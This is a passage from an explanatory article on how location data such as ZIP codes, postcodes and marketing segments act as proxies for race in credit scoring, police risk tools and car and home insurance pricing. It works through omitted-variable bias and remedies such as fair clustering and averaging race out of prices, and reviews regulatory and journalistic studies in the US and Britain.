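Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers in both segments. But an analyst who had only the last column and the racial make-up of each segment would see a default rate of 10% in the segment that is half Black and 4% in the segment that is one-sixth Black. A straight line through those two points would predict a default rate of 19% for Black borrowers and 1% for white borrowers. The real rates differ by less than one point, so the analyst would have mistaken a difference between neighbourhoods for a difference between races.

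American credit law has encouraged firms to use group averages. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars companies from using a person's credit report for marketing unless they make a firm offer of credit or insurance. Experian, quoted by the Senate committee, said it therefore developed a product summarising the credit activity of whole neighbourhoods. Equifax also sold averaged credit scores for marketing, and it told the committee that many of its products gave the same score to everyone in a ZIP+4 code, a small subdivision of a ZIP code. With a shared score, a careful borrower whose neighbours have missed payments would look like a poor prospect.

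If a firm knows nothing else about someone, the average for their segment may be its best guess. A wrong guess does little harm when the firm is deciding who might want a catalogue, but much more when the police use the same segments to decide how to treat a suspect.

### Mosaic in police custody

In 2016 Durham police in northern England installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help officers make custody decisions. It was trained on 104,000 past custody records and predicted whether a suspect was at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) revealed that HART's inputs included Experian's Mosaic. A suspect's forecast could therefore depend on whether Experian had labelled their area "Asian Heritage" or "Disconnected Youth". The criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials later found that the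 police had used HART to profile over 12,000 people.

Postcodes also created a risk of feedback. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a draft academic article on HART that explains this risk. If the police concentrate on areas with high forecasts, they will arrest more people there. When the force retrains the model on those arrests, the model forecasts even higher risk in those areas, and their residents attract even more police attention. This could happen even if the residents committed no more crime than people elsewhere.

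Durham police stopped using Mosaic in 2018. Big Brother Watch takes credit for the decision, which it says came less than three weeks after its report. The Law Gazette confirms that Durham said it had removed the data, and reports that Experian denied the categories were offensive. The publicity may have hastened a change that was already under way. The draft article said that the force was already updating HART and aimed to remove one of its two postcode variables. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a press report, also describes changes made out of concern that the tool could discriminate against people from poorer areas.

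### Fair clustering

Another approach is to build the clusters so that none of them divides people by race. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, propose a method for doing this. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (2019) gives their measure of balance, which for a cluster containing both Black and white people is

balance = min(Black/white, white/Black)

where each word stands for the number of people in that group. Balance is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when one group is absent. The analyst sets a minimum that every cluster must meet.

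Chierichetti and colleagues first divide people into very small sets, called fairlets, that already meet the minimum. If the minimum is 1, a fairlet could be one Black person and one white person with similar characteristics. An ordinary clustering algorithm then merges the fairlets into clusters. The clusters also meet the minimum. For example, if no fairlet has more than two white people for each Black person, no combination of fairlets does either. However, some people end up in a cluster whose centre is not the nearest to them. Finding the best fairlets can also take an impractical amount of computing, so the paper provides faster approximate methods.

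In the six-neighbourhood city, "Renters" has a balance of 1 and "Owners" a balance of 0.2. The city has one Black resident for every two white residents, a balance of 0.5. If the analyst clustered individuals and required a balance of at least 0.5 in every segment, each segment would have to match the city's ratio exactly. A lender that refused whole segments would then turn away the same share of Black residents as of white residents.

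A slightly weaker rule, with a minimum of 0.4, would allow a large gap between the refusal rates for Black and white residents. One segment could contain 475 Black and 190 white residents, and the other could contain everyone else. A lender that refused the smaller segment would turn away 23.75% of Black residents and 4.75% of white residents, a gap of 19 points.

Even exact balance guarantees equal treatment only if the firm treats everyone in a segment alike. A lender could still use postcodes to choose among a segment's members, which would bring back the racial gap.

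Treating everyone in a segment alike can also serve one group worse than another. Suppose a segment contains 100 Black households that each earn $20,000 and 200 white households that each earn $50,000. The average income is $40,000, which is $10,000 less than each white household earns and $20,000 more than each Black household earns. A loan designed for the average income could be affordable for every white household but ruinous for every Black household. The average is closer to the white households' income because there are more of them, and a rule about the number of people in each segment does not prevent this.

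Fair clustering also requires the analyst to know or estimate each person's race, which American lenders outside the mortgage market seldom have on record.

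## How a location variable picks up the effect of race

A lender that includes neighbourhood in its model but leaves out race will often misestimate the effect of neighbourhood. If race predicts losses and racial makeup varies between neighbourhoods, the estimate for neighbourhood will include part of the effect of race. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it can make location a proxy for race even if nobody at the lender intended it.

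### The arithmetic

Suppose a lender's expected loss on a loan, in dollars, is

loss = α + β × location + γ × group

where location is 1 in a district called Eastgate and 0 in Westgate, and group is 1 for Black borrowers and 0 for white ones. β is the difference between the districts for borrowers of the same race, and γ is the difference between the races within a district. If the lender leaves out group, the difference it finds between the districts is

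β + γδ

where δ is the Black share of borrowers in Eastgate minus the Black share in Westgate. Each Black borrower adds γ to a district's total loss, so the district with more Black borrowers has a higher average even if the place itself makes no difference.

Let α = 100, β = 20 and γ = 50. Each district has 1,000 borrowers. Black borrowers make up 80% of the total in Eastgate and 20% in Westgate.

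| Expected loss | Eastgate | Westgate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | $170 | $150 | $20 |
| White borrowers | $120 | $100 | $20 |
| All borrowers | $160 | $110 | $50 |

A lender without data on race sees only the last row. Since δ is 0.6, the model estimates a location effect of 20 + 50 × 0.6 = 50, of which 30 comes from race. If the lender charges everyone the average loss for their district, white borrowers in Eastgate pay $40 more than their loans cost the lender, and Black borrowers in Westgate pay $40 less. Across both districts, Black borrowers pay $150 on average and white borrowers pay $120.

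The bias disappears if either γ or δ is zero. In the earlier Riverside and Hillcrest example, β is zero in the version where the lender found a proxy unaided, and the four-point difference in default rates is γ (eight points) times δ (0.5). In the version with only a correlation, γ is zero and the whole difference is β. When two districts are the same size and the two groups are also equal in size, as in Eastgate and Westgate, δ equals the dissimilarity index, so for a given γ the bias grows with segregation.

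Many real variables fall between these two versions. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a policyholder's native language with diabetes. Native language may do little in a pricing model except indicate race. Diabetes raises health costs directly, but it is also more common in some ethnic groups, so an insurer's estimate of its cost may include some of the effect of ethnicity.

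Omitted-variable bias can also hide a real effect. If the Black borrowers lived mostly in Westgate, δ would be −0.6 and the model would learn an Eastgate coefficient of 20 − 30 = −10. It would rate Eastgate as the safer district, although every borrower there costs $20 more than a borrower of the same race in Westgate.

### What the group effect stands for

γ measures whatever differs between the groups that the rest of the model fails to capture. It doesn't imply anything innate. Suppose low savings add $100 to the expected loss, and 70% of Black borrowers but only 20% of white borrowers have low savings, whichever district they live in. A model without savings would then find a group effect of $50. Once the lender adds savings, γ falls to zero and the estimate for location returns to 20.

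Past discrimination may be one reason for such a difference, since families shut out of the mortgage market had less chance to build wealth through owning a home. The way a firm records outcomes can also create a group effect. If a lender gives white borrowers longer to catch up before it records a default, Black borrowers will have a higher recorded default rate even if both groups miss the same number of payments.

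Race can also stand in for location. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) studied car insurance and found that insurers paid out 63% more to African American customers than to non-Hispanic white customers on comprehensive cover, which includes theft, after allowing for other risk factors. But the FTC had no good measure of local theft risk, and crime statistics showed that African Americans were much more likely to have a car stolen, so it suggested that race was probably picking up differences between neighbourhoods. Adding race to such a model could make location look less important than it is.

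### Deleting the ZIP code

If a lender worried about the $50 estimate deletes the district from its model, it removes the real location effect as well as the part due to race, and other variables can reintroduce both.

Suppose the lender still records which of two branches a borrower applied to. In both racial groups, 90% of Eastgate borrowers and 10% of Westgate borrowers use the eastern branch. The average loss is then $155 at the eastern branch and $115 at the western one. The model has recovered $40 of the original $50 difference, and race still accounts for three fifths of that $40.

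If the model also uses a second clue, such as the supermarket where the borrower shops, that is as accurate as the first and has unrelated errors, the two clues agree for 82% of borrowers. When both point to Eastgate, about 99% of the borrowers live there, and the model predicts a loss of $159. When both point to Westgate, it predicts $111. For these borrowers, deleting the district barely changes the model's predictions.

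The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes a test of how well other inputs compensate for a missing one. Its researchers built a credit-scoring model from 19 characteristics of people's credit records, then removed each characteristic in turn and re-estimated the model. For most groups, the average score moved by a point or less on a scale from 0 to 100, because the remaining characteristics overlapped with the missing one. None of the 19 characteristics was a ZIP code, so the experiment shows that inputs to a credit model overlap, but not that a model can recover race from location.

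The one clear exception was the average age of a person's accounts. Among people with clean records, removing this variable raised the average score of people under 30 by 5.4 points and that of recent immigrants by 6.7 points. Deletion can therefore change a group's scores when a variable has no close substitute, but here it made the scores less accurate. It was also the wrong correction, because the variable partly stood in for a person's age and this had made its weight too small, as in the example where the Black borrowers live in Westgate. Re-estimating the weight with age in the model removed most of the distortion and reduced accuracy less than deletion did.

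In 2019 Michigan barred car insurers from setting prices by ZIP code or credit score. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* reports that insurers still charged the state's highest rates in the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents. Insurers could still use insurance scores based on credit information, which may have replaced some of the information the ban removed. But prices alone don't show how much of the price difference came from proxies for race and how much from real differences in local risk.

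### Estimating with race, then averaging it out

The alternative is to include race while estimating the model and remove it before setting prices. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind, and Lindholm and colleagues describe their own as essentially the same. The Markup credits an earlier version of the idea to the economist John Yinger, in a 2002 book on mortgages. The method has three steps:

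1. Estimate the model with race included, so that location no longer absorbs its effect.
2. Predict each person's loss once for every racial group, keeping everything else about them the same.
3. Average those predictions, using the same weights for everyone.

In symbols, if μ(x, d) is the expected loss for someone with permitted characteristics x and race d, the price is

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d)

where the sum runs over the racial groups and P(d) is each group's share of all customers. A model that ignores race in effect calculates

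μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x)

where P(d | x) is the group's share among people with those same characteristics. The second formula gives a resident of Eastgate an 80% weight on the Black borrowers' loss because 80% of the people there are Black. The first gives it a weight of 50% everywhere.

Eastgate's price is therefore the average of $170 and $120, or $145. Westgate's is the average of $150 and $100, or $125. The location gap is back to $20. The lender still collects the same total, and two people who differ only in race pay the same price.

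Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data in which women claim more often than men and 85% of smokers are women, against 30% of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores gender, it expects 0.229 claims from each smoker. Part of that figure comes from women's higher claim rate, which raises the price for smokers of both sexes. Averaging over gender lowers the figure for smokers to 0.200 and raises the figure for non-smokers from 0.176 to 0.184.

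In this case the averaged prices would cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. The insurer can fix this by changing the weights. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the groups' actual shares the most natural choice but allows other weights that make total prices match total claims. Here, raising women's weight from their actual share of 44.8% to 48.3% brings the total to 112.

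### Objections to averaging

The method requires firms to use race in order to remove its effect. The Markup quotes Yinger's summary of the legal problem, which is that including race is disparate treatment and leaving it out is likely to cause disparate impact. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) quotes American credit rules that allow a credit-scoring system to use age as a variable, but no other prohibited characteristic. A defender of the method can reply that race isn't a variable in the finished score, since changing a person's race would leave their price the same. Lindholm and colleagues don't claim that their definitions match any country's law.

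Public opinion may be as much of an obstacle. The creator of HunchLab, a system that predicted where crimes would occur, told The Markup that his team left race out because including it was so hard to justify to the public.

Many firms also lack data on race, as the section on fair clustering noted. The Markup describes a proposal to record race for only some customers, perhaps in return for a discount, and use a neural network to correct the model for everyone. People who accept a discount may differ from those who refuse, so this could introduce new errors.

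Segregation creates a harder data problem. If no white borrowers live in a district, a lender has no record of what they would cost there and can't take the average. Lindholm and colleagues describe the same problem for an insurer that records whether customers attended a girls' college. The insurer could assume that men and women differ by the same percentage everywhere, but it couldn't check this for the college, which has no male graduates. The method is therefore least reliable in the most segregated places, where omitted-variable bias may well be largest.

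Averaging also makes prices somewhat less accurate, because the part of the location estimate that comes from race helps to predict losses. The table below compares three rules for Eastgate and Westgate. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the price and the average cost of a borrower in the same group and district.

| Pricing rule | Eastgate | Westgate | Typical error | Racial gap in average price |
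|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use location, ignore race | $160 | $110 | $20 | $30 |
| Average race out | $145 | $125 | $25 | $12 |
| Delete location | $135 | $135 | $32 | $0 |

Averaging is less accurate than ignoring race but more accurate than deleting location, because it keeps the $20 effect of the location itself. Pope and Sydnor likewise say their method removes proxy effects and predicts better than banning contentious variables. The zero in the last row is correct only if the lender has no branch records or other information that reveals the district.

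A lender that averaged on its own would lose customers in Westgate, where it would charge $125 and a rival that ignored race could charge $110. It would keep its customers in Eastgate, whose loans cost $15 more on average than it charged them. Imposing the rule on the whole market would stop rivals from undercutting it in this way. The Markup cites research using data on French car insurance, which found that consumers as a whole were better off when methods of this kind applied to every insurer.

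Some critics will object that averaging does too little. The remaining $12 gap arises because more Black borrowers live in the district with higher losses. If Eastgate is riskier because lenders once refused to invest there, the method still charges its residents for the added risk. Lindholm and colleagues accept that their adjustment isn't designed to correct historical injustice. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of prices that are free of proxy discrimination but fail all three usual tests of fairness between groups.

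Prince and Schwarcz list models of this kind among several possible remedies for proxy discrimination. If a firm can measure the underlying cause, such as savings, measuring it is simpler and avoids the legal problem. If it can't, and both groups live in every area, averaging seems the best of the three rules in the table for a regulator who wants to remove the proxy effect and keep real differences in risk.

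### How large the effect is in credit scores

The example uses a large group effect to make the arithmetic clear. In 2007 two federal agencies, acting on the same instruction from Congress, measured how much real credit-based scores act as a proxy for race.

The Federal Reserve combined 301,536 anonymous credit records with Social Security data on race. On its 100-point credit score scale, Black people scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white people. To test whether the model's weights partly reflected race, the researchers re-estimated them in two ways. One version used only white people's records, so no variable could predict default by indicating who was Black. The other used everyone's records and included race when estimating the weights but not when calculating scores, much as in the averaging method.

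Both versions raised the average score for Black people by only 0.1 point and predicted default about as well as the original. Scores changed by five points or more for only about 2% of people. The Federal Reserve attributed this mainly to the weak correlations between race and the characteristics in its model, none of which exceeded 0.1. These correlations did not make the characteristics a useful substitute for race, although the 28.3-point gap suggests that weak correlations can add up.

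These results provide little evidence about ZIP codes, because the scores were calculated from credit records alone. They also do not explain the gap, because the Federal Reserve had no data on wealth, employment or education. The researchers used white borrowers for the first version because no other group was large enough, and they acknowledged that the choice of group can affect the conclusions.

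In a 2025 paper, Sandy and colleagues, who work at economic consulting firms, repeated the exercise with March 2010 records of about 500,000 people in North Carolina. They didn't know the formula behind VantageScore, a commercial credit score that runs from 300 to 850, so they approximated it with a regression on credit characteristics, which explained 75% of the variation in scores. They also didn't know each person's race, so they used the racial make-up of the person's ZIP code.

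Among people with the same measured credit characteristics, those in a ZIP code that was 45.2% Black scored 9.2 points lower than those in one that was 3.5% Black. When Sandy and colleagues used the racial make-up of mortgage applicants instead of residents, a similar comparison showed a difference of 8.7 points. Among people who already had a mortgage, the difference was between four and five points.

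VantageScore's published list of inputs doesn't include location, so this difference is probably not a direct penalty for living in a Black neighbourhood. The regression left a quarter of the variation unexplained, and some of the missing credit details probably differ between neighbourhoods. Racial make-up could be picking up their effect, which would itself be omitted-variable bias. Nine points is a small difference on this scale, but it could matter to someone just below a lender's cut-off.

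Sandy and colleagues also repeated the Federal Reserve's test. They re-estimated the regression using only ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were white, then used it to predict scores in the tenth of ZIP codes with the highest share of Black applicants. The average prediction was 658.7, compared with 658.9 from the original regression. This agrees with the 2007 result, though the data cover only one state in one month and the test uses an approximation of the score. Neither study rules out stronger proxy effects in newer, more flexible models.

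The FTC study is the most relevant to location because it tested a location variable as well as credit scores. The FTC first estimated how much each variable raised a group's predicted insurance claims. It then recalculated the increase using the variable's effect from a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The drop from the first estimate to the second measures how much of the variable's impact on the group came from acting as a proxy.

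| Variable | African Americans, without controls | African Americans, with controls | Hispanics, without controls | Hispanics, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-based insurance score | 10% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Location | 5.4% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Past claims | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Years with the insurer | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

About a ninth of the credit score's impact on African Americans was a proxy effect. The size of this effect varied with the type of cover, and there was none for damage to other people's property. For comprehensive cover, customers in the lowest tenth of scores had 1.95 times the risk of those in the highest tenth, and this fell to 1.74 times with the controls. Race may have been standing in for local theft in this type of cover. Scores also predicted claims within each racial group, so they weren't only a proxy for race.

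The findings were disputed. The trade news site insideARM reported that the data came from five insurers with 27% of the market, and that one of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the data's integrity. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) called the study biased industry propaganda. The exact percentages warrant caution because the industry helped supply the data.

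The proxy effect accounted for about 13% of location's impact on African Americans and a third of its impact on Hispanics. In Eastgate and Westgate, it accounts for 60%, because averaging race out cuts the racial price gap from $30 to $12. But the FTC created its location measure for the study, using only claims for damage to other people's property. Insurers' own territories could carry more or less information about race.

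## Insurance priced by postcode

Most car and home insurers charge more in some places than in others, a practice called territorial rating. Insurers draw their own territories, and one company divides Michigan into more than 170,000. Insurers say the price in each territory reflects the cost of claims there, but critics say minority neighbourhoods pay more than their claims justify. Testing that criticism requires data on both losses and prices, and several of the best-known investigations had only price data.

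### How an insurer builds its territories

A car insurer starts with a base rate and multiplies it by a number for each rating factor, such as the driver's age. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) explains that a multiplier of 1.07 raises that part of the price by 7%, and that Michigan's largest insurers list up to about 75 factors. The multiplier for location comes from a calculation like this one, for an invented district called Millbrook:

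1. **Measure losses.** Millbrook has 2,000 insured cars, which produce 160 claims a year averaging $10,000. The loss is $800 per car.
2. **Remove what other factors explain.** Given their ages, cars and driving records, Millbrook's drivers would cost $640 each in an average district. Millbrook's ratio is 800/640, or 1.25.
3. **Smooth towards the neighbours.** A few bad crashes could distort a record of 160 claims, so the insurer mixes in the ratio for the surrounding districts, which is 1.50. A common rule gives the district's own record a weight of √(n/N), where n is its number of claims and N is the number the insurer considers enough. If N is 1,000, the weight is 0.4 and the smoothed ratio is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.50 = 1.40.
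4. **Group districts into bands.** Millbrook joins the other districts with ratios between 1.35 and 1.55.
5. **Set a multiplier for each band.** The band's average is 1.45, so a driver who would pay $600 in an average district pays $870 in Millbrook.

On Millbrook's own record the driver would have paid $750. The other $120 comes from the claims of people in other districts.

Race can affect this price even if the insurer never records it. Step 2 removes only the effects of what the insurer measures, so the location ratio can still absorb part of the effect of race through omitted-variable bias. Smoothing can then spread the effect, because mostly Black districts in a segregated city tend to border other mostly Black districts. The Markup found a 2014 State Farm patent that describes combining the risk data for each square on a map with data from the adjacent squares. State Farm didn't say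 whether it uses the method in Michigan.

An insurer also decides how small to make its territories, and smaller ones can separate racial groups more sharply. It may then choose a multiplier that differs from what the estimated cost would justify, for instance by charging more where customers seem unlikely to switch insurers, which many states forbid.

Comparing prices with losses can expose an extra charge of this last kind, but not omitted-variable bias. In the Eastgate and Westgate example, each district's price matched its average loss despite the bias.

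### Prices and losses in four American states

In 2015 the Consumer Federation of America found that car insurance cost 70% more on average in mainly African American neighbourhoods than elsewhere. An industry association replied that rates were colour-blind and based solely on risk. The news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested that claim in 2017. They asked every state for insurers' losses by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them.

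ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* used each insurer's quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and excellent credit. It compared the quote in each ZIP code with the average amount that all insurers had paid out there in liability claims per insured car. For each insurer, it then estimated how price rose with losses, separately for minority ZIP codes and other ZIP codes. If losses alone explained prices, the two curves would be about the same.

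Among ZIP codes with similarly high losses, 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois charged at least 10% more in minority areas. So did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. In Illinois and Missouri, a minority area was one where more than half of residents belonged to minorities. In Texas and California, it was one where more than 66% did. California's minority areas also had low incomes and many uninsured drivers.

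Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the industry and the insurance regulators of California and Illinois called ProPublica's findings inaccurate, and that critics objected to the use of a single example driver. ProPublica had found similar results for all 44 driver profiles in its data. The industry-backed Insurance Information Institute argued that the reporters weren't comparing like with like (*I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Insurance Journal, 2017).

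That objection has some force. The losses cover all drivers and all levels of cover, but the quotes are for a careful teacher who buys fairly generous cover. If people in minority areas buy less cover, insurers pay out less there for the same accident, and the recorded losses understate what the teacher's policy would cost. California's data largely avoid this problem because they count payouts only up to the minimum level of cover, but some gaps remained there.

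An insurer's own losses may also differ from the average for all insurers. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide. Using Nationwide's own losses raised the gap at its subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%.

Much of the gap in Illinois was between Chicago and the rest of the state. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, which prevents insurers from dividing the city by race but still lets them charge less in the suburbs. State Farm's prices in minority areas were 19% higher than in areas of similar risk across the state, but there was almost no difference within the city. ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* notes that many insurers charged one price across Chicago but less in suburbs with similar risk.

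Earlier studies had disagreed. In 2007 Paul Ong and Michael Stoll of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined prices in Los Angeles by ZIP code and by company. After allowing for risk factors, they found that what they called redlining factors were still associated with the cost of insurance. A 1998 study of Missouri by researchers at the University of South Carolina used insurers' losses by ZIP code and found no evidence of racial discrimination, but it didn't examine companies individually. ProPublica later found gaps in Missouri that ranged from zero at one company to 41% at another, so an average across companies could hide large gaps at some of them.

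### The "ethnicity penalty" in Britain

In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice published *Discriminatory pricing*, which it called exploratory. The paper reported that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The figure came from the budgets of over 18,000 people who had asked the charity for help with debt. The charity also collected quotes in different areas and found that crime, deprivation and population density couldn't explain the higher prices in areas with large communities of colour.

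*Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 15,000 people. It estimated that, after adjusting for age, gender and income, people of colour paid £864 a year and white people £616. The study had no data on claims, and its model explained only about a fifth of the variation in what people paid. It therefore shows a difference between groups, but not whether insurers charged either group more than its claims cost.

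In LBC's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers replied that two people of different ethnicities who share a postcode and all other rating factors would pay the same premium. This rules out direct use of ethnicity, but not the use of postcode as a proxy for it.

In December 2025 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a study using data that Citizens Advice had lacked. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed about 6 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. They matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of a census area of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They adjusted the premiums for the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and policy details.

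The last column below is the part of the average premium that remained associated with the area's minority population after these adjustments.

| Area | Minority ethnic residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without the adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. Reynolds, an FCA director, accepts in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator doesn't know what causes the rest and probably can't know. He suggests motoring convictions, fixed costs and uncertainty about risk as possible reasons.

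This is strong evidence against a large charge on top of expected claims. It is weaker evidence against proxy discrimination, because the expected claims cost is the insurer's own forecast. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* that such forecasts may draw on local crime data and the insurer's past claims in an area. If a forecast partly uses location as a stand-in for ethnicity, adjusting for the forecast hides that effect.

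The researchers also compared the forecasts with actual payouts. On average, forecasts exceeded payouts by about the same amount everywhere except in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents, where the difference was slightly larger. This suggests that insurers weren't greatly overestimating claims in most minority areas. But 53% of the payout figures were zero or missing, so the researchers couldn't repeat the main analysis with actual payouts.

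### Michigan's ban on ZIP codes

Michigan's 2019 reform banned pricing by "postal zone" but allowed insurers to group risks "by territory". To examine what insurers did next, The Markup and the Detroit newsroom Outlier Media used the companies' filings with the state to isolate the part of each price that depended on location. For each insurer, the table shows the share of the state's Black residents and the share of its white residents who lived in the fifth of territories with the highest location charges.

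| Insurer | Territories before | Territories after | Black residents in top fifth | White residents in top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | ZIP codes | 78,015 grid squares | 69% | 28% |
| Auto Club | Counties | Census tracts | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Census block groups | Census block groups | 57% | 7% |
| Liberty Mutual | ZIP codes | 83 counties | 76% | 41% |
| State Farm | ZIP codes | 176,725 grid squares | 62% | under 10% |

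Most of these insurers switched to pricing by smaller areas, but Allstate largely kept its old prices. It calculated the price for each new square from the old ZIP code prices to avoid sudden changes for customers. The Markup found that 84% of the borders where Allstate's location charge jumped by at least 10% followed approximate ZIP code boundaries.

Only Allstate and Liberty Mutual had filed enough data to compare prices with those before the reform. At both, the share of Black residents living in the most expensive territories rose by two percentage points. The share of white residents living there rose by more, from 19% to 28% at Allstate and from 26% to 41% at Liberty Mutual, so the racial gap narrowed. But these figures measure how many people live in expensive territories, not how much they pay. Half the state's population lives in Liberty Mutual's most expensive fifth of counties,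 so part of the change reflects the larger territories.

The sharpest differences were along 8 Mile Road, Detroit's northern boundary, where State Farm's location charges were about 40% higher on average just south of the road than just north of it. In one pair of neighbourhoods, the mostly Black one in Detroit had a median income about 20% higher than the mostly white one in the suburb of Ferndale, but its location charge was about double, so income can't explain the difference. Race alone can't explain all of the boundary's effect, because State Farm also charged more on the Detroit side when the neighbourhoods on both sides were over 80% Black.

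Insurers and the state regulator criticised The Markup for not comparing prices with losses. Auto Club said crowded roads lead to more crashes and claims in cities cost more because of litigation. Other companies cited medical costs, repair prices, fraud and uninsured drivers, and readers asked about theft.

The Markup tested two of these explanations indirectly. To check the effect of theft, it excluded coverage for crime, and the average share of Black residents in the most expensive territories barely changed. To check the effect of density, it looked only at the most densely populated fifth of each insurer's territories. Within that fifth of Auto Club's territories, over 70% of Black residents but only about 25% of white residents lived where location charges were highest. Neither check accounts for crash frequency or the cost of lawsuits. The investigation therefore shows a large disparate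 impact that the ban did little to reduce, but it doesn't show that Detroit's drivers pay more than their claims cost.

High prices may also raise the cost of claims. The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024) cites an estimate that 60% of Detroit's drivers had no insurance before the reform. One insurer suggested that uninsured drivers make claims more expensive for everyone else. If so, when high prices push people out of insurance, the remaining customers pay even more.

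### Limiting the weight of location

California lets insurers use ZIP codes, but location must count for less than a person's driving record. ProPublica describes strict rules on the evidence insurers need to use location. They may use one factor for how often claims occur in an area and another for how much those claims cost. A company needs data from at least 6,000 accidents to rely on its own figures for a ZIP code. If it has fewer, it must add the state's data, and if there are still too few accidents, it may group ZIP codes.

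Some companies group ZIP codes with k-means, an algorithm marketers also use to build segments. ProPublica found that the insurers with the largest racial gaps in California all grouped ZIP codes in this way. It suggested that grouping could give a risky area with few customers the lower average price of its region. If such areas are mostly white, their customers would pay less than those in minority areas with the same losses.

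Gaps above 10% were still much rarer in California than in lightly regulated Illinois. The comparison is rough because ProPublica defined minority areas differently in the two states, but it suggests that limiting how much location can affect premiums works better than banning one way of drawing insurance territories.

Washington, D.C., bans all location-based pricing for car insurance. Its regulator, DISB, tested for bias by inferring policyholders' race from their names and addresses. According to The Markup, the study found that Black policyholders still paid more than white ones between 2019 and 2021, and also cost insurers more in claims. Banning location-based pricing therefore doesn't remove a gap that comes from other factors. Colorado is instead developing rules for testing insurers' models for proxies.

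Britain has no comparable limit on postcodes. Financial Institutions News reports that a government taskforce on motor insurance said the FCA could consider restricting the risk factors firms use, or making firms publish their pricing models. In response to its findings, the FCA emphasised reducing the cost of claims.

### Home insurance

Recent American research has turned to home insurance, which mortgage lenders require. *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Consumer Federation of America, compared quotes for an identical house and owner in almost 33,000 ZIP codes. Before the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, the average annual premium was $3,184 where white households were the largest group, $3,684 where Black households were, and $4,134 where Hispanic households were.

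| Adjusted for | Extra cost in Black ZIP codes | Extra cost in Hispanic ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 30% |
| State | 12% | 9% |
| State and weather risk | 15% | 14% |
| All of these, plus housing age, housing density, and the frequency and size of claims | 10% | 11% |

Most of the Hispanic gap disappears after adjusting for state, because many Hispanic households live in states with high premiums, such as Florida and Texas. The gaps also vary widely between states. Before adjusting for local risk, premiums in Michigan were 74% higher in Black ZIP codes than in white ones, while in North Carolina they were 32% lower.

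The remaining 10% is hard to interpret. The Consumer Federation of America reports that 7.92% of policies in Black ZIP codes led to a claim, and the average claim was $16,176. In white ZIP codes the figures were 5.47% and $18,989. Multiplying the claim rate by the average claim gives about $1,280 per policy in Black ZIP codes and $1,040 in white ones. This 23% difference is larger than the original 16% gap in premiums.

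This calculation is crude, because it multiplies averages and ignores differences between states. But the study's adjustment has a related weakness, because the quotes assume a house that would cost $350,000 to rebuild, while the claims come from the houses people actually own. If houses in Black areas are cheaper to rebuild, their claims will be smaller, and the model will underestimate the cost of insuring the standard house there. The researchers also had to estimate claims for the 23% of ZIP codes where data were missing. They say their method doesn't prove that racial composition causes higher premiums.

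Cornelissen and colleagues recommend banning territories as small as a ZIP code and requiring insurers to publish data on individual policies, as mortgage lenders already do for loans. Larger territories would reduce the gap between neighbourhoods by spreading costs, so policyholders in some low-risk areas would pay more. Public data would help researchers compare each insurer's prices with its own losses.

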